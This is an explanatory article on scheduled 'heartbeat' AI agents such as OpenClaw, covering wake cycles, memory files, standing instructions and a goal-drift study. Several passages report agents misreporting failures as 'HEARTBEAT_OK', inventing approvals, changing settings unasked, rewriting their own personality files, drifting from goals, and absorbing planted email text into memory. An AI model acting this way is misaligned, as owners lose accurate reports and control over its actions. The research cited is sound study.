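# Heartbeat agents: AI systems that act on their own schedule without new instructions

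## What a heartbeat agent is and how it differs from an assistant

A heartbeat agent is an AI system that works towards goals its owner set earlier. A timer or an outside event starts it repeatedly, so nobody has to send it a message first. The best-known example is OpenClaw, a free program that spread quickly in early 2026. Its timer, called the heartbeat, starts the agent every 30 minutes by default. Google and OpenAI have since released similar agents to the public. These agents differ from familiar AI assistants, such as a chatbot in a browser tab, which answer a message and then stop.

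Suppose the owner of a small firm expects a customer to pay an invoice by the first of the month. On the fifth, she opens a chat window and asks an assistant whether the money has come. The assistant searches her mailbox, finds no confirmation and tells her so, perhaps offering to draft a reminder. She accepts or declines and closes the window. If the customer writes that afternoon to dispute the amount, the assistant does nothing about it until she asks again.

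With a heartbeat agent, she writes the instructions once, telling it to watch for this payment and chase the customer if the money is more than three days late. Every half hour the timer starts the agent, which reads her note, checks the new mail, and either acts or stops until the next run. By the fifth it has checked about 200 times and nearly always found nothing. Then it drafts a reminder, or sends one if she has allowed that. If the customer rang her the evening before to say the money was on its way, the agent may well go ahead anyway, because she never told it about the call.

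### Terms

Both versions of the job depend on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A language model cannot open a mailbox by itself, so the software around it provides tools, which are functions such as searching mail, writing a file or filling in a web form. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model calls a tool, the software runs it, and the result comes back to the model as more text. This repeats until the model makes no more tool calls. The assistant in the invoice example may therefore be an agent too, and a capable one can work for hours on a single request. It is still an assistant because it acts only in response to a user's message and stops when the reply or the requested task is done.

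The run is a useful unit for describing agents that start without a message. Anthropic's developer guide *Building always-on agents* (2026) defines a run as one stretch of work in which the agent receives an event, completes its task, saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep. The run takes place inside a session, the transcript of messages and tool calls. While the agent sleeps, no model is working and nobody is paying for one.

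Persistent state is whatever survives the sleep, such as files, memories, task lists and schedules. The note about the invoice is a standing instruction, one kept in persistent state that the agent reads and follows again in later runs. Cloudflare, which hosts such software, describes agents in its *Long-running agents* documentation as "durable identities, not always-on processes". Stored data and schedules survive a restart, but anything held only in working memory is lost.

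Every agent has a deployer and a model provider. The deployer is the person or organisation that starts the agent and gives it access to accounts and tools, which in the example is the owner of the firm. The model provider is the company that supplies the language model. OpenAI supplies both its agent product and the model inside it, but an OpenClaw user installs the program on her own machine and connects it to a model from Anthropic, DeepSeek, OpenAI or another provider. The people who wrote OpenClaw's timer may therefore have had no contact with those who trained the model.

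### Five points of comparison

| | Assistant | Heartbeat agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work | The user, with a message | A timer or an outside event, and the user whenever she likes |
| What ends it | The reply, or the end of the requested task | Each run ends by itself; the cycle ends only when someone changes the schedule or removes the agent |
| What it remembers | The conversation, and sometimes saved facts about the user | Notes, task lists, schedules and standing instructions that shape later runs |
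| Who is present | The user, usually | Often nobody |
| What access stays open | Connections that lie idle until the user returns | The same connections, in use day and night |

Assistants and heartbeat agents differ most in how they start and end. An assistant does nothing after its last reply, but a heartbeat agent can report that a job is finished and start again half an hour later, because the timer keeps running whatever the report said. To stop the timer in OpenClaw, the owner has to set the interval to zero.

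Heartbeat agents differ from assistants in degree when it comes to memory, since many assistants also keep facts about their users between chats, but the difference can still matter in practice. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that a user can ask the agent not to use a piece of information but cannot delete individual memories. To clear what the agent has retained, the user has to delete the whole agent.

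A heartbeat agent can work when nobody is present, and vendors advertise this. Google promotes its agent, Gemini Spark, as working while the laptop is closed or the phone is locked. As of April 2026, OpenClaw ran the heartbeat by default but sent the result to an outside messaging channel only if the owner had chosen one. An owner who kept the default settings could therefore have an agent working all day and hear nothing from it.

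An assistant and a heartbeat agent may have identical permissions to a user's mailbox, and both can stay connected after a chat ends. But only the heartbeat agent uses that access while the user is away.

### A message, an event or a clock

An agent's work can start with a message from the user, an event such as an incoming email, or a scheduled time, and one product may offer all three. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), written for the product's Australian launch, gives sample instructions of each kind. In one, a user asks the agent to find her wedding replies in Gmail and put the dietary restrictions into a table. Another tells the agent to copy the details into a travel spreadsheet whenever a booking confirmation arrives. Others tell it to look for local events every Friday at 8am and, on the first of each month, to check the past month's invoices for price rises.

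Besides emails, programmers often use webhooks to start an agent. A webhook is an automatic message that one web service sends to another when something happens. According to the consultancy HatchWorks, Anthropic's Claude Code Routines, released in 2026, can start on a schedule, on a webhook or on an event at GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code. Unlike a schedule, an outside event lets someone other than the deployer choose when the agent runs. For example, if any incoming email starts a run, anyone who knows the address can start one.

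*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study whose appendix explains how OpenClaw works, distinguishes heartbeats from cron jobs, the programmers' name for scheduled jobs. A cron job is for a task that must run at a precise time or for a single reminder. A heartbeat also runs on a schedule, but it prompts the agent to read a checklist and bring up anything that needs attention, so the model has to judge whether there is anything to do. For example, one line in OpenClaw's sample checklist reads "Quick scan: anything urgent in inboxes?", and the model has to work out what counts as urgent.

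In practice, the distinction between a heartbeat and a scheduled job is not always clear. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the manual page for a rival agent called Hermes, gives an example in which a user asks the agent to check every 15 minutes whether an automated software test has finished, and to send a summary when it has. This is called a heartbeat but is very nearly a scheduled job. The agent's remaining discretion is in judging whether anything meaningful has changed. If nothing has, the prompt that comes with each heartbeat tells it to reply briefly and stop.

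To the model, a scheduled heartbeat can look much like a message from a person, even though there may be nobody there. OpenClaw sends the heartbeat's text to the model as a user message, in the place where the owner's words would otherwise appear, although the surrounding software marks the run as a heartbeat internally.

### Two definitions of "always-on"

Vendors usually call these products always-on agents, though Anthropic acknowledges that such an agent "is not actually 'always on'" and spends most of its time asleep. Anthropic uses the term for agents that are stateful and proactive, meaning that they manage context across sessions and act without direct supervision.

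*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 research works, defines an always-on agent as one whose behaviour depends on state it accumulated earlier, beyond the current prompt or task. To qualify, an agent must keep its identity across sessions or restarts, own lasting state that it can change, and be able to use that state in later action. None of these conditions requires a timer, so an agent that runs only when its user opens it can qualify. Running every second is not enough if the agent wipes its state between requests.

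The two definitions classify an ordinary chatbot with a memory differently. If the chatbot saved the fact that its user is vegetarian and booked a suitable restaurant the next time she asked, Ding and colleagues would call it an always-on agent because an old record shaped a new action, but it would not fit Anthropic's description because it waited for her to ask.

A good argument for the wider test is that a lapsed permission or a false note causes harm when the agent relies on it, whether a clock or a person started the run. But the survey acknowledges that the risks differ. The question for a scheduled agent is when it should act on stored material at all, while for an agent that a user opens, it is whether material from an earlier session still justifies what the user is now asking for. The survey also notes that its counts of published work combine the two kinds, so its figures can't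 be assumed to apply to agents on timers.

The term "heartbeat agent" is narrower than both. A timer or event must wake the agent repeatedly, and the agent must keep state between runs and decide each time it wakes whether to act. OpenClaw qualifies when its heartbeat is switched on, as does Gemini Spark once a user has given it a recurring instruction that leaves it something to judge. The remembering chatbot does not qualify, because only its user can start it. Nor does a coding agent that works through the night on one request, because a person started that run and nothing will start another. A nightly script that compiles the same report regardless of circumstances does not qualify either. Scheduled jobs in general are borderline, and qualify once the agent reads its own notes from earlier runs and can conclude that there is nothing to do.

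A heartbeat agent does not need a assigned task. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of the code and prompts behind AI companions, describes a program called pulse whose heartbeat prompt lets the model choose between exploring, creating something, contacting the user or resting. Activity resets its timer, and the user can set quiet hours. Leon, another program in the study, searches its memory and the current context for something worth raising, and may find nothing. If the user rejects a suggestion, Leon waits longer before making the next one.

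Product labels are little help in sorting these cases because companies use the word "assistant" differently. Google calls Gemini Spark an "active partner" and contrasts it with a "reactive assistant" that answers questions. OpenAI calls its dots agents "proactive personal assistants", and they look for ways to help before the user asks.

### Where the word came from

"Heartbeat" is a much older term in distributed computing, where many machines share one job. Each machine sends a short signal at regular intervals, often every few seconds. If several in a row fail to arrive, the other machines treat it as failed and take over its work.

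Engineers still use the word this way, including for AI agents. In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for how agents report their condition, a heartbeat is a small message that proves the agent is alive, and it should carry a counter that rises as the work advances. The agent sends that message to whoever is monitoring it, whereas OpenClaw's heartbeat goes from a timer to the agent and starts it working. A "heartbeat" entry in a log may therefore record either that an agent reported in or that it started a new run, so a deployer should check which is meant.

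The word "heartbeat" reached language-model agents with yet another meaning, an extra step triggered by a tool call rather than by a clock. *MemGPT* (2023) presented a system that manages a language model's limited memory the way an operating system manages a computer's. Letta's *Heartbeats (legacy)*, documentation for the software that grew out of that system, credits the paper with the term. When the model called a tool, it could set a flag named request_heartbeat to get another step once the tool finished. If the tool failed, the software granted the extra step automatically.

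Yet MemGPT also had a scheduled trigger, under a different name. Four kinds of input could start the model: user messages, system warnings, user actions such as logging in, and timed events on a regular schedule. *MemGPT* says the timed events let the system run "unprompted". The mechanism was therefore published by October 2023, more than two years before OpenClaw made it popular.

### From OpenClaw to dots

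Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the software that became OpenClaw in November 2025 and gave it its present name at the end of January 2026. People run it on their own computers and talk to it through messaging services such as Signal or Telegram. By 2 March, about 247,000 GitHub users had starred the project, which shows interest but is a poor measure of how many people were running it. The half-hourly heartbeat was still the default in OpenClaw's documentation that July.

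Early opinion was divided. In a February article for Fortune, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, Goldman (2026) quoted the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis describing how he woke to find that his agent had done eight hours of work overnight. She also quoted Bret Greenstein, the chief AI officer of a consulting firm, who compared such an agent to a toddler in need of supervision, and she reported that early users spent much of their time checking logs and stepping in. These are anecdotes, and the models have improved since. Anthropic attributed the renewed interest in late 2026 to the newest models' better judgement and to falling costs. It reported that Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one benchmark of long coding tasks, compared with 40% less on typical workloads. Anthropic sells those models, but its point about cost is plausible because an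 agent on a half-hourly timer can run 48 times a day, and the deployer pays even for runs that find nothing.

Google announced Gemini Spark on 19 May 2026, and Gizmodo (2026) treated it as a response to OpenClaw. In one demonstration, Spark compiled a list of what each guest was bringing to a street party and updated it whenever a new email about the party arrived.

Meta followed with Muse on 8 September, and the market research firm Sensor Tower has estimated its usage. *Meta’s new Muse AI app tops charts, draws strong reviews*, in The Business Times, reported 902,000 downloads in the first six days. Exame's *Muse, IA da Meta, supera 10 milhões de downloads nos EUA* (2026) reported 10.9 million by 20 October, all but 0.7 million of them in the United States. Muse had about 2.5 million daily users on 16 October. It is unclear how much of this is heartbeat use. Exame describes an agent that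 does what people ask and keeps working after they close the app, but that could also describe a long task that someone requested and that runs without a timer.

OpenAI introduced dots on 29 September. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud. When it has no assigned task, it does research in the background through the user's connected apps, though The Indian Express reported that it can only read in that mode. In OpenAI's consumer examples of starting without a request, a dot notices that the internet bill has gone up and looks for a better deal, or sees that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and, once the user approves, begins a refund request. The Indian Express article also named Instinct, SpaceXAI's Grok Bot and Microsoft's Autopilot as competitors.

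On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month plan, and to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*, and the Gemini app had passed 900 million monthly users by May, according to Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026). These users are the potential audience for agents, though most of them may never set one up. OpenAI switches dots on by default for businesses on ChatGPT Enterprise, and an organisation that does not want them has to turn them off.

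## How an agent wakes up and decides whether to act

OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, a manual page from July 2026, describes the steps of the original heartbeat's wake cycle in detail and includes the exact prompt that the model receives. OpenClaw has since replaced this mechanism, but its replacement and the rival agent Hermes follow much the same cycle.

### One waking, step by step

The timer is part of the Gateway, a program that stays running on the owner's computer and carries messages between her chat apps and the model. By default, it goes off every half hour, or every hour if she connects through an Anthropic login.

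Before calling the model, the Gateway runs some simple checks. It skips the run if the time falls outside any active hours the owner has set. If the agent is busy with a conversation or a scheduled job, the Gateway tries again later. It also skips the run if HEARTBEAT.md, the text file that holds the owner's checklist, contains only headings and blank lines, to avoid paying for a needless model call. If the file doesn't exist, the run goes ahead "and the model decides what to do", so an owner who wants a quieter agent can get one by emptying the file but not by deleting it.

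When the checks pass, the Gateway sends the model a fixed four-sentence prompt to read HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, and reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needs attention. The prompt also includes the instruction "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats", which matters because the heartbeat runs by default in the owner's main conversation, where the model can see last week's unfinished requests as well as today's checklist.

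The model then works through the checklist with its tools. If an item is about urgent mail, the model searches the inbox, reads the results, and may open a message or draft a reply. The owner can give each item its own interval, such as 30 minutes for the inbox and two hours for the calendar. When intervals are set, the Gateway includes only the items that are due and skips the run if none are. It stops any run that lasts more than ten minutes, unless the owner sets another limit.

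The run ends with a reply, which is either an alert or HEARTBEAT_OK. In outline:

```
every 30 minutes:
    if outside active hours, or the checklist is blank: skip
    if the agent is busy: try again later
    send the fixed prompt to the model
    while the model calls a tool:
        run the tool and return the result
    take the model's final reply
    if it starts or ends with HEARTBEAT_OK
       and the rest is 300 characters or less:
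        discard the whole reply
    otherwise, if the owner has chosen a channel:
        send the reply there
```

The 300-character allowance presumably exists because models often add a polite sentence after the marker. But it can also cause the Gateway to discard a short warning, such as "HEARTBEAT_OK, but the Harris invoice is now ten days late." *MacAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on Apple computers, reprints OpenClaw's standing instructions, which tell the model to leave the marker out of any alert. Whether the owner hears about the invoice therefore depends partly on the model following that instruction.

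### A day of 48 wakings

Suppose the owner of the small firm in the invoice example runs OpenClaw with its default settings, except that alerts go to her phone. Her checklist covers looking for urgent mail, filing suppliers' invoices and watching for late payments. The timer is due to go off 48 times a day. The mix of results below is hypothetical, but each result is possible under OpenClaw's rules.

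| What happened | Wakings | What reached her phone |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found nothing and replied HEARTBEAT_OK | 38 | Nothing |
| It filed a supplier's invoice, then replied HEARTBEAT_OK with a one-line note | 3 | Nothing |
| It found a disputed invoice at 9:30 and a bounced payment at 16:00, and wrote alerts | 2 | Two messages |
| It put HEARTBEAT_OK in front of a short warning about a late payment | 1 | Nothing |
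| A power cut kept the computer off from just before 2:00 until just before 4:00 | 4 | Nothing |

She gets two messages. On chat apps that support typing indicators, OpenClaw also shows one while a heartbeat runs, so she may see the agent typing and then receive nothing.

The other 46 wakings look the same on her phone. In most of them there was nothing to do, but in three the agent changed her files without telling her, and in five something went wrong. A fault can even look like a normal result. For example, if the agent's mail login expired and the search came back empty, the model might treat that as an empty inbox and reply HEARTBEAT_OK.

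She can set OpenClaw to send her the HEARTBEAT_OK replies too. A missing reply would then suggest a failure, but she would get about 40 extra messages a day. She still couldn't tell from a HEARTBEAT_OK whether the agent had found nothing or had filed an invoice. To find out, she would have to read the session transcript, because the ordinary chat history hides heartbeat prompts and bare acknowledgements.

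In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined the version of 24 January 2026 and pointed out that many users may never open that transcript. A fix proposed in February, after their experiments, would remove the HEARTBEAT_OK turns from it. This would keep the conversation tidy but also remove some of the evidence that a careful owner might want.

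In the two-week trial behind *Agents of Chaos*, which used early software, scheduled tasks "frequently failed to fire". People had to notice the failure, then restart a job or tell an agent by hand to check its email. An upgrade on 10 February fixed some of these problems, so the trial is a poor guide to how often heartbeats fail now. But the researchers relied heavily on somebody noticing failures, which is harder for an owner who expects to hear nothing most of the time.

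### The five parts of an always-on agent

Anthropic divides the system around an always-on agent into an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. This division helps people trace faults, because a payment reminder that never went out could have failed at any of the five.

An **event inbox** holds emails, webhooks and timer signals until a worker program takes them out for the agent to handle. In its simplest form, it is a database table. If each source called the agent directly instead, two events that arrived together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. According to Cloudflare's documentation on long-running agents, a service may resend a webhook, so the agent has to recognise when the same event enters the inbox twice. Otherwise, a customer could get two reminders for one invoice.

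A developer, an owner or the agent itself sets a **timer** with a task and a time or interval, and the timer produces an event when the task is due. Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks* describes two problems with this. An agent that schedules its daily report every time it starts could create a duplicate schedule after each restart, so Cloudflare reuses an identical recurring schedule if one exists. Jobs can also overlap if one is still running when the next is due. Cloudflare prevents this for tasks that run at a fixed interval, but not for those on a cron schedule.

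An agent's memory consists of what it saved during earlier runs, and each time it wakes, the model receives some of that memory as text. Information can get lost, but the model can also misread a complete record. In *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context*, Saboo and Dong (2026) write that when an agent waits three days for a signature and then resumes with its entire history, the model frequently "remembers" approvals that nobody gave, or skips steps because it assumes they are finished. Saboo and Dong give no failure rate, and they work at Google and are promoting its tools for building agents. Still, their remedy of storing the current step explicitly is sensible, because the model then does not have to work it out from hundreds of old messages.

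When the model proposes an action, the permission system allows it, asks someone for approval or blocks it. Anthropic's own apps let users choose one of these responses for each action. If the settings are too loose, the agent may send an email it should only have drafted, and if they are too strict, a run at 3am may stop at a question nobody will read until morning. Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that nobody can be relied on to check each step its business agents take, so "the limits have to be built into the system itself". One such limit is a list of the only hosts the agent may contact. Customers who run the agent's working environment enforce that list in their own firewall, and may configure it incorrectly.

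The **outbox** takes the result of a run and sends the owner a message, or sometimes nothing. In July, OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks* listed a chat channel, a webhook and "nowhere" as possible destinations. The discarded warning in the example day was an outbox failure, because the agent had found the late payment and written the warning. A message can also reach the wrong people. OpenClaw could send alerts to the channel the owner had used last, and if that was a group chat, the group would read about her customer's debts.

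### Shared conversations, fresh sessions and self-set alarms

OpenClaw ran its heartbeat in the main conversation so that the model could use what the owner had been discussing. If she mentioned yesterday that Harris had promised to pay on Friday, the model can take that into account. But each run sends the whole conversation to the model again. OpenClaw estimates that this takes about 100,000 tokens, the word fragments by which model providers charge, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for a run in a fresh session. At 48 runs a day, that is 4.8 million tokens rather than at most 240,000.

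Sharing a conversation also means that heartbeats can affect the owner's chats. Zhang and colleagues object that text the agent reads in the background, such as a stranger's email, stays in the context it uses to answer her later. According to OpenClaw's manual, if an owner runs heartbeats on a small model to save money, that model may still be running when she next writes, and it may be unable to hold the whole conversation.

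A scheduled job in a fresh session avoids both problems, but the agent has no record of Friday's promise unless someone has written it into the job or the agent's notes. This setup suits work that needs no background, such as a monthly list of unpaid invoices. OpenClaw also reported failures in these jobs more reliably. If the model or its provider failed, OpenClaw counted an error and sent a failure notification even when the run had produced no reply.

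Hermes offers both arrangements. Nous Research recommends a heartbeat if the recurring prompt needs the conversation, and a scheduled job if it doesn't. A Hermes heartbeat belongs to one conversation, whereas OpenClaw's belonged to the agent as a whole. It waits until that conversation is idle, and a user's message always goes ahead of it. If several intervals pass while the agent is busy or switched off, the heartbeat runs once afterwards, not once for each missed interval. In a messaging app, the heartbeat ends when the user resets or leaves the conversation.

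Hermes also differs in when it sends messages. A heartbeat with nothing to report can send nothing, but failures and requests for approval stay visible. The software counts each time a heartbeat fires, but Nous Research warns that the count doesn't prove that the model answered or that a message arrived.

Cloudflare supplies components that developers use to build their own agents. These agents go to sleep after about two minutes without work, until an alarm, an email, a web request or another program wakes them. If 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, only about 100 are running at any moment. Cloudflare provides no standard checklist or heartbeat prompt, so the developer decides what an agent does when it wakes. In Cloudflare's example of a project-management agent, a 9am alarm starts a function that looks for overdue tasks. Such a function can run without calling a model, in which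 case no judgement is involved.

Some agents schedule their own next wake-up. Cloudflare's project manager agent does this while it waits for another service to make a video. It checks after a minute, and if the video isn't ready, it schedules another check. The delay between checks grows by a minute at a time until it reaches ten minutes. Ordinary code calculates the delay, rather than the model.

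Leaving the next waking to the model is riskier, because it may fail to schedule it. *Building Autonomous Agent Infrastructure* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes an agent that was supposed to put each follow-up task into a calendar. It failed to do so three times in one week, and the person working with it complained that it planned the next task every time but never created the event. This is a single anecdote, but unless a fixed timer is also running, one omission can end the work without any error message. OpenClaw now lists a "dynamic cadence" among its scheduling options, along with triggers that watch for a condition.

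### OpenClaw retires the heartbeat

By November 2026, OpenClaw had replaced its separate heartbeat mechanism with ordinary automation jobs, like those for reminders or morning reports, according to its *Heartbeat migration*. An upgrade tool called Doctor converts each old heartbeat into a job that the owner can edit, with its own schedule, prompt, model, delivery settings and run history. A private notepad called scratch replaces HEARTBEAT.md.

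A new installation still wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, now through a job called Proactive check, which runs in the main conversation once the agent is idle. The model still has to judge what deserves attention, so an agent with this job is still a heartbeat agent. By default, the new job messages the owner directly, whereas the old heartbeat didn't send its results anywhere until she chose a channel.

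When an agent sends no message, the run history can help its owner find out why. OpenClaw documents commands for listing jobs, opening one and reading its past runs. A check with nothing to report now returns NO_REPLY, and the agent can record a meaningful result without sending a message. Errors still count as failures. After the power cut in the example, the owner could look for the gap between 2:00 and 4:00. The history may not include the three filed invoices unless the agent recorded a note about them.

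She can also split the work into separate jobs, whereas the old design kept the whole checklist in a single file. Late payments could be one job and the calendar another, each with its own hours and prompt, and she could change or delete one without affecting the other. While a job runs, the agent can edit that job's scratch, but this doesn't give it access to other jobs.

Doctor archives HEARTBEAT.md and removes it, and OpenClaw no longer reads the file during runs. If the owner later creates a new one and writes "stop chasing Harris" in it, Doctor will report that the file exists without reading it, and the reminders will continue. OpenClaw has also dropped the old heartbeat's suppression of duplicate messages, so an unpaid invoice could produce the same alert every half hour unless she words the job's prompt to prevent it.

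### Is proactive behaviour only scheduled input?

A sceptic could say that none of this is proactive. Alpha Insights' blog post *OpenClaw* (February 2026) calls such behaviour "just scheduled + event-driven input". It describes the system as a loop in which inputs join a queue, the agent takes a turn and acts, and the software saves the new state. On this view, the impression that the agent is alive comes from inputs that keep arriving while the owner isn't typing, "not from independent reasoning".

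The sceptic is right that the model does not usually wake itself. OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks* states that the scheduler runs in the Gateway, "not inside the model". Vendors' language can make it sound as if the model decides when to wake. Cloudflare advertises agents that "take initiative", but the features it lists under that heading are scheduled tasks and responses to emails and webhooks.

The schedule determines only when the model runs. In the example day, the Gateway sent the same prompt 44 times, and the agent did nothing on some runs and filed an invoice or wrote to the owner on others. HEARTBEAT.md doesn't define "urgent" or say what to do about a disputed invoice, so the model has to decide both. A spam filter also treats different messages differently, and nobody calls it proactive, but someone wrote its rules and can look up why it caught a message. A sceptic can reply that the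 agent was still responding to input, since the mail had changed between runs. That is equally true of every answer a chatbot gives, so it doesn't explain what is special about heartbeats.

Designers also take precautions to stop these agents from inventing work. OpenClaw's prompt included an instruction not to infer old tasks from earlier chats, and Hermes has what Nous Research calls a "don't-invent-work guard". A nightly backup script needs no such precautions because it doesn't choose its own tasks.

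*Simulating Human Cognition* (Su, 2026) proposes a system in which a regular heartbeat triggers a scheduler, which picks a mental activity such as planning, criticism or recall. Su writes the choice as z = π(s, d), where s is the system's current state, d is information from its surroundings and history, and π is a policy learned from records of earlier runs. The heartbeat determines only when the system makes this choice, so the policy can change with experience while the clock stays the same.

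Early evidence suggests that models make little use of this freedom. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could have carried on towards a goal by writing next steps into HEARTBEAT.md or scheduling jobs for themselves, but they very rarely did. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to act on their own. The faulty timers may partly explain this, but the researchers did not see agents work this way unprompted after the repairs either.

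On the same laboratory's website, Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents taking more initiative. When an email connection crashed, they reportedly logged in again and updated their settings "at 3 AM, without being asked". Both accounts can be true, since "very rarely" allows exceptions. The study deserves more weight, because the website is a showcase that the agents apparently helped to write, and it includes no log of the repair. But the models in the study, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, date from early 2026, and newer ones may well take more initiative.

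The sceptic's point is only partly reassuring for a deployer. Cloudflare tells developers that a scheduled task can do anything a user's message can, including sending email and changing stored data. The deployer can learn from the schedule exactly when her agent will next run, but not what it will do.

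## How goals and instructions carry over between runs

A heartbeat agent's actions in any run depend heavily on text saved during earlier runs. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what the software saves to disk, and "there is no hidden state". If an agent emails a customer at 3am, its owner can therefore often find part of the reason in a file.

### What survives a run

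OpenClaw keeps most of this text as plain files in one folder, the workspace. At the start of a new session, it copies several of these files into the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before any conversation.

| File | What it holds | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Working rules, such as when to ask first | Every new session |
| SOUL.md | Personality, tone and boundaries | Every new session |
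| USER.md | The owner's preferences, written as commands | Every new session |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Sessions in the owner's main conversation |
| Daily notes | A running log, one file per day | Recent notes at the start of a session, older ones if the agent searches for them |
| Scratch | The checklist for one scheduled job | When that job runs |

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) sorts OpenClaw's files by function. Skills, which are small programs with instructions, determine what the agent can do. SOUL.md, USER.md and AGENTS.md set its identity and rules, and MEMORY.md holds what it knows.

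Besides memory, Ding and colleagues count permissions, login credentials, and commitments in the outside world, such as a half-completed purchase, as persistent state. A saved login can keep granting access long after the owner meant it to expire. Their survey found that researchers have focused more on how agents store and retrieve persistent state than on how to control it or undo its effects.

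### How a request becomes a standing instruction

An owner can create a standing instruction on purpose. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* explains how to grant an agent "permanent operating authority" over a defined piece of work, such as compiling and sending a report every Friday. The owner sets the scope and decides when the agent should involve her, and she knows the order exists.

A request can also become a standing instruction without anyone intending it. Under OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the suggested working rules as of November 2026, the agent should write things down as it goes. Suppose the owner of the small firm is annoyed because Harris has ignored two reminders. The sequence below is hypothetical but uses only the steps in the template.

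1. On Monday she tells the agent to send Harris another reminder and copy in his accountant. "Remember, he ignores us otherwise," she adds.
2. The agent sends the email and records the episode in that day's note, with her reason.
3. A few days later, a scheduled job reviews the recent notes and moves lasting preferences into USER.md. The template asks for commands that begin with words like "Always", "Never" or "Prefer", and it asks the agent to leave out dates. The agent writes "Always copy Harris's accountant into payment reminders."
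4. OpenClaw starts a new session and puts USER.md into the system prompt. Monday's conversation is no longer in front of the model.
5. Two months later, another Harris invoice is three days late. The half-hourly check finds it, the model reads the rule, and the accountant gets a copy of what should have been a friendly first reminder.

The mistake happens in step 3. The template calls only for stable preferences, so a good model might interpret what she said as applying to one invoice. But the template also lets an agent review and update USER.md without asking, so she may never see the new line.

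By step 5, the agent is following its own paraphrase of her words. The model receives this rule in the same block of text as rules she typed herself, with nothing to distinguish them. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nanobot, a small open-source agent that works much like OpenClaw, even inserts MEMORY.md under an instruction to apply saved preferences "as standing instructions, no confirmation needed".

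Ding and colleagues suggest establishing six things about any stored item, and the Harris rule does badly on most of them. There is no record of who authorised it or where it came from. It began as a remark about Harris's habits and is now a command, and its scope has grown from one invoice to all of them. The owner can change the rule if she finds it, but she can't recall the emails already sent because of it.

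OpenClaw's documentation recommends that a memory note state its limits whenever losing the timing, authority or expiry "could cause the agent to do the wrong thing later". This advice is hard to reconcile with a USER.md that leaves out dates. OpenClaw keeps the format short because everything in the file counts towards a budget of 4,000 characters. The template tells the agent to replace a preference when it changes and to keep the history in the daily notes, which works if somebody mentions the change.

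Chatbots have a version of this problem. OpenAI gives the example of ChatGPT remembering that a user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday, which is no longer true once Sunday arrives. But a chatbot's outdated memory has no effect until the user next writes. Companies now run background processes to keep memories in order, which several call "dreaming". OpenClaw's version distils daily notes into MEMORY.md, and Anthropic (2026) describes one that checks and enriches its hosted agents' memory between sessions.

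### An identity file the agent may edit

SOUL.md is unusual among OpenClaw's files because its default text invites the agent to rewrite it. The *SOUL.md template* ends by describing the file as "yours to evolve" as the agent learns who it is. The template also includes an instruction to tell the user about any change, but the agent may edit that instruction too.

An edit to an agent's personality file can matter more than a wrong fact about an invoice. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* notes that the file "has real weight" because the software includes it in normal sessions, and recommends using it for tone, humour, bluntness and boundaries. If an agent edits the file to make itself blunter one week, it starts the next week from that description and may edit it again.

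*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) studied thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. None of them had permission to write to its own SOUL.md, the file that describes its personality. The paper cites as a reason the personality drift that the programmer Scott Shambaugh had documented in the agent MJ Rathbun. The study was also comparing personalities, so an agent that rewrote its own would have spoiled the experiment. Ordinary deployers can take the same precaution, but they then have to make any changes to the personality themselves.

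### Goal drift

An agent can also gradually depart from its assigned goal even if the goal's wording never changes. This gradual departure is called goal drift. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) presented an influential test of it at AIES, a conference on AI and ethics.

Each model played a portfolio manager at a fictional investment firm. Its system prompt set one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The available stocks were either profitable and dirty or unprofitable and clean, so every purchase served one goal at the expense of the other. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received news articles and emails that argued for the other goal but never ordered it to switch. The researchers scored drift as

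GD = φ_b − φ_e

where φ_b is the share of the budget that the model put into the right stocks in a baseline run without pressure, and φ_e is the share under pressure. They counted a negative result as zero. A model that invested 80% correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure therefore scored 0.2.

All four models drifted from their goals. With a prompt that simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more forceful prompt, which said this was the model's only goal, sharply reduced drift.

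In a second, harder test, the model pursued a temporary goal for up to 64 quarters, then had to notice that this phase was over and return to its main goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks after the switch in all 240 runs. In the longest version with added pressure, however, it kept many of the wrong stocks it already held, scoring 0.72 on a separate measure of inaction. Most models likewise applied the main goal to new decisions but left old holdings in place. A heartbeat agent might similarly follow a new instruction but leave last month's scheduled jobs running, though the study did not test that.

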